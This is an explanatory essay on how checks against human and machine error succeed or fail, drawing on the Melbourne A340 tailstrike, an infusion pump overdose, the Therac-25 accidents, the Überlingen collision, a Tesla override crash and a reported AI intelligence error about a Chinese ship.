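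Both operating pilots told the investigators that they had seen these checks catch errors before and expected another crew member to catch any error in the laptop figures. But a pilot who expects a later check to find an error has less reason to pursue a doubt now, and if everyone relies on later checks, those checks will catch fewer errors than the crew expects.

### Seventy-two seconds on the runway

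The crew could still recover during the take-off by pushing the thrust levers fully forward. The captain called for full thrust 72 seconds after the aircraft began to roll, when 229 metres of runway remained and the tail had already struck the ground. The crew acted without first looking for the cause. The aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway, hit a light and several antennas, and climbed away. The crew later jettisoned fuel and landed safely at Melbourne.

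With the right settings, the aircraft should have reached 149 knots after 1,710 metres. Instead, it took 2,418 metres to reach 144 knots. The crew could not easily notice this because no cockpit instrument showed the distance covered or the acceleration they needed.

The pilots also could not reliably judge acceleration by feel. Airlines often use reduced thrust to save wear on the engines, so acceleration varies widely between normal take-offs. Of two earlier flights by the same aircraft, the second was 8% heavier at take-off, but its peak acceleration was 44% lower. (The ATSB gives the difference as 80%, apparently because it divided by the smaller figure.) All four pilots thought the acceleration of flight 407 was typical of a heavy A340.

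### A pump set ten times too high

The patient whose pump ran at 68 mL an hour instead of 6.8 had fewer safeguards. According to Thimbleby and Cairns, the pump's decimal point key needed more force than its digit keys, so a nurse could easily think she had pressed it when the pump had not registered the press. The pump gave no feedback about the missed press. To catch the error, someone had to compare the number on the pump with the ordered rate.

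At ten times the rate, there is also less time to correct the error. For example, a 50 mL syringe that should last more than seven hours would be empty in 44 minutes. A nurse who came back after an hour would return after the patient had received all of it.

The incident report that Thimbleby and Cairns quote states that the pump did not malfunction but that flaws in its design may have contributed. The patient died the next day, but this does not establish that the overdose was the only cause. Investigators attributed the error to the nurse, although a log that records only "68" cannot show which keys she pressed. The Melbourne investigators had a voice recording and an altered digit on a flight plan to help them trace the slip.

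### "Malfunction 54"

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with an electron beam or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal.

In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. Most of her treatments used X-rays, so this was probably a slip of habit. She noticed, moved the cursor back and corrected it within a few seconds. The screen then showed the right treatment, but a software fault left the machine set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. It fired a beam at X-ray strength without the equipment that should have spread and weakened it.

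The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The only explanation on the sheet attached to the machine was that this was a "dose input 2" error, so the operator could not tell from it what had happened or whether the patient was in danger. The display also wrongly showed that the patient had received far less than the prescribed dose, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it.

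The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as she had learned to do when the machine paused, and it fired again. On most days this was a reasonable response, because the machine stopped often and the cause was usually harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator knew from experience that the messages rarely mattered, but she could not tell from this one that the fault was serious.

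The patient knew immediately something was wrong, because the first shot felt like an electric shock. The operator, in another room, could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient was trying to get up when the second shot hit him, and he died five months later.

The manufacturer's engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the fault and failed. The clinic put the machine back into use, and within days a second patient received a fatal overdose after the same quick correction and the same message. The clinic's physicist then worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will. They found that it depended on how fast she typed, so the engineers had probably entered the data too slowly to trigger it.

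A clearer message might have prevented the second shot, but the first had already delivered a massive overdose. To prevent the first, the machine needed a safeguard that acted before the beam came on. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault, but separate hardware blocked unsafe combinations, so the fault blew fuses and did not injure patients.

### Two orders above Überlingen

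Just before midnight on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two screens and also trying to arrange the landing of a delayed Airbus. Maintenance had limited his conflict-warning system and disabled his main telephone lines.

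According to the German investigators' 2004 report, the controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) in the two aircraft instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. These systems exchange signals so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

The Tupolev's crew had little time to choose between two opposite orders. One of the pilots pointed out that the TCAS order was to climb, but they had already begun to descend, and the controller repeated his instruction. He could not see the TCAS orders on his screen. He believed he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. They reported this by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not take it in. All 71 people on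 the two aircraft died.

Controllers in Karlsruhe had also seen the aircraft converging. They repeatedly tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through.

### Why TCAS now comes first

The German investigators found that the rules in force at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a crew should do if TCAS and a controller disagreed. The Tupolev's documents described the controller as the more important safeguard.

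Under procedures that the International Civil Aviation Organization revised in 2003, pilots must follow an order from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the order. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

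It might seem that a rule putting the controller first would have worked equally well, provided that everyone followed it. The possible combinations show why it would not:

| | Boeing descends, as TCAS ordered | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS ordered | Aircraft separate | Aircraft separate |
| Tupolev descends, as the controller ordered | Aircraft stay close | Aircraft separate |

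If the rule had been that a controller's order overrides TCAS, the two aircraft would still have collided. The Tupolev would have descended on the controller's order, and the Boeing, which the controller had not told to change height, would have descended on its TCAS order. The rule would have been safe only if the controller had seen both TCAS orders and given both aircraft new instructions in about half a minute.

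The case for putting TCAS first is that it gives both crews coordinated orders, updates them about once a second, and has one narrow task. This holds even if its judgement is no better than a person's. TCAS can still go wrong if one crew disobeys, though a later version is better at detecting this and reversing its order to the other aircraft. Warnings that an aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground take priority over TCAS, which cannot assess those dangers as well as the systems that issue the warnings.

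A dispatcher and her route planner would need different rules. If the planner has sent the crew south because of a mistyped fuel figure, its order should not override the captain's reading of the gauge. In both cases, the people involved need to know the order of priority beforehand, because they will not have time to work it out when the instructions conflict.

### When the driver prevails

Driver-assistance systems often let the driver's input override the system's. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles an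 hour when it crashed.

Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. His statement is compatible with the official finding, because he could have turned the software on and then overridden it with the pedal. The local news site Covering Katy reported that prosecutors had charged him with manslaughter before the preliminary report came out.

The pedal data show how the driver overrode the software, but not why he pressed the pedal. Someone who means to accelerate and someone who mistakes the accelerator for the brake can produce the same reading. Letting the driver override the software is useful when the software is wrong and the driver needs to escape danger. But under the same rule, a driver who presses the wrong pedal also overrides the software, and at 70 miles an hour the car covers 100 metres in about three seconds. The preliminary findings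 may change, and they do not establish that a different rule would have prevented this crash.

### A boarding called off

The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a case in which people caught a machine error in time. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report falsely stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

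According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", but CNN could not establish what the cargo was.

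An analyst had given an AI chatbot details from the ship's manifest, along with classified intercepts and public information. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Its readers would have seen a finished assessment in a familiar format, and could not have judged it properly without checking the material behind it.

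Somebody found the mistake shortly before the operation. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts" with checking the underlying information and finding the error, though it also attributes the discovery to "officials". Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cautions that CNN's story does not establish exactly how the error came to light. So it is unclear whether a required check caught the error or somebody happened to be suspicious.

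CNN's account of the case supports only a finding of over-reliance, because it does not establish that the analyst had contrary evidence. Keating goes further, calling the case a textbook example of automation bias.

Several news outlets carried the story, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), but they were repeating CNN's account, so their reports are not independent evidence for it.

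Keating also discusses a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the same war. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated data in a targeting system probably caused it, though the system's role is still in dispute. The system's maker, Palantir, has since changed it to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. This could help if the review brings in newer information, but rechecking the same old data would probably produce the same target.

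### Where the checks got their information

Two checks that share a source can both miss the same error, as the earlier arithmetic showed. These cases show that even an independent source helps only if its information reaches someone who can act on it.

| Case | Independent information | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 407 | The weight in the flight computer | The pilots skipped or misread the comparisons |
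| Infusion pump | The ordered rate | Nobody used it to correct the pump in time |
| Therac-25 in Tyler | The patient's own experience | The operator could not see or hear him |
| Überlingen | TCAS orders and the Karlsruhe controllers | The Tupolev's crew followed the other order, and Karlsruhe could not reach Zurich |
| Chinese ship | The material behind the intelligence report | Someone reviewed it before the boarding |

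The typing error on flight 407 changed the weight in the laptop but not the one in the flight computer, so most of the crew's comparisons could have exposed it. Reading back the engine and speed settings could not have done so, because both copies came from the laptop. The first officer read out weights from two sources, but he expected them to match and read them as if they did. The captain would have had a better chance of catching the error if he had read the laptop's figure himself. Software could also have compared the two weights directly, without relying on two busy pilots to notice the difference.

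The Therac-25 displayed a low dose because the overdose had overwhelmed its instruments. This was worse than displaying no dose, because it gave the operator a reason to continue. A working intercom would have helped more than a second display of the same reading.

The Katy case does not fit easily into this comparison because the preliminary findings do not identify a check that could have stopped the car. It does raise a similar question about whether the evidence is independent. The news site Covering Katy reported that the official findings "independently corroborate" information Tesla had already released. If Tesla's information also came from the car's recorded data, the two accounts share a source, although the NTSB has its own investigators.

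### Why these reports cannot give error rates

Accident reports leave out nearly all the occasions when a check worked. If pilots at one airline make 10,000 weight-entry slips and catch 99% of them, while pilots at another make 200 and catch half, 100 slips get through at each airline. If one slip at each then causes an accident, the two accident reports would look alike, each describing a crew whose checks all failed, even though the first airline's checks are far better.

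The ATSB reviewed 20 years of errors in take-off calculations and found at least one serious event a year. The worst, at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, killed all seven people aboard a Boeing 747 freighter. The review included only reported or investigated events, so the true number could be higher. It also cannot show how many wrong weights crews corrected before take-off, which both pilots of flight 407 had seen happen.

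The same problem makes it hard to judge causes. Flight 407's cockpit was busy before departure, with engineers talking, a food delivery and a discussion of the departure route. The investigators had good reason to think this distracted the pilots. But to measure how much distraction raises the risk, they would need recordings of ordinary departures, many of which may have been just as busy. The ship case has the opposite bias. It became public because people talked to CNN about a narrow escape. Such a story would leave out false reports that analysts quietly discarded and those that nobody has yet found to be false.

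Hindsight also makes warnings seem more obvious than they were. A reader who knows that 262.9 is wrong will notice the first 2, but to the first officer it looked like a small copying error of the kind people correct all the time. *A340 Tailstrike Melbourne Airport* (Ballard, 2021), a presentation by one of the bureau's investigators, lists 275 passengers where the official report has 257. A reader who compares the two will see the difference, but 275 looks normal on its own.

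Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by finding out what was normal beforehand. The ATSB examined 87 earlier flights by the four pilots and found that the wrong take-off figures were within the range they had recently seen. This comparison is much better evidence than whether the figures look suspicious now. Investigators need to be similarly careful with pilots' memories. The first officer could not at first say when he had changed the 2 to a 3, and remembered only after hearing the cockpit recording. His account fits the recording, but the recording may also have shaped what he remembered.

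A single well-documented accident can still disprove a claim that something cannot happen. After the first overdose in Tyler, a Therac-25 engineer told the clinic that the machine could not overdose a patient. The physicist and the operator later reproduced the fault, which disproved the engineer's claim without any data on accident rates.

A report can also help another crew recognise a problem they have never experienced. The captain of flight 407 told investigators that he called for full thrust partly because he remembered reading about an earlier take-off in Johannesburg by another of the airline's A340s.
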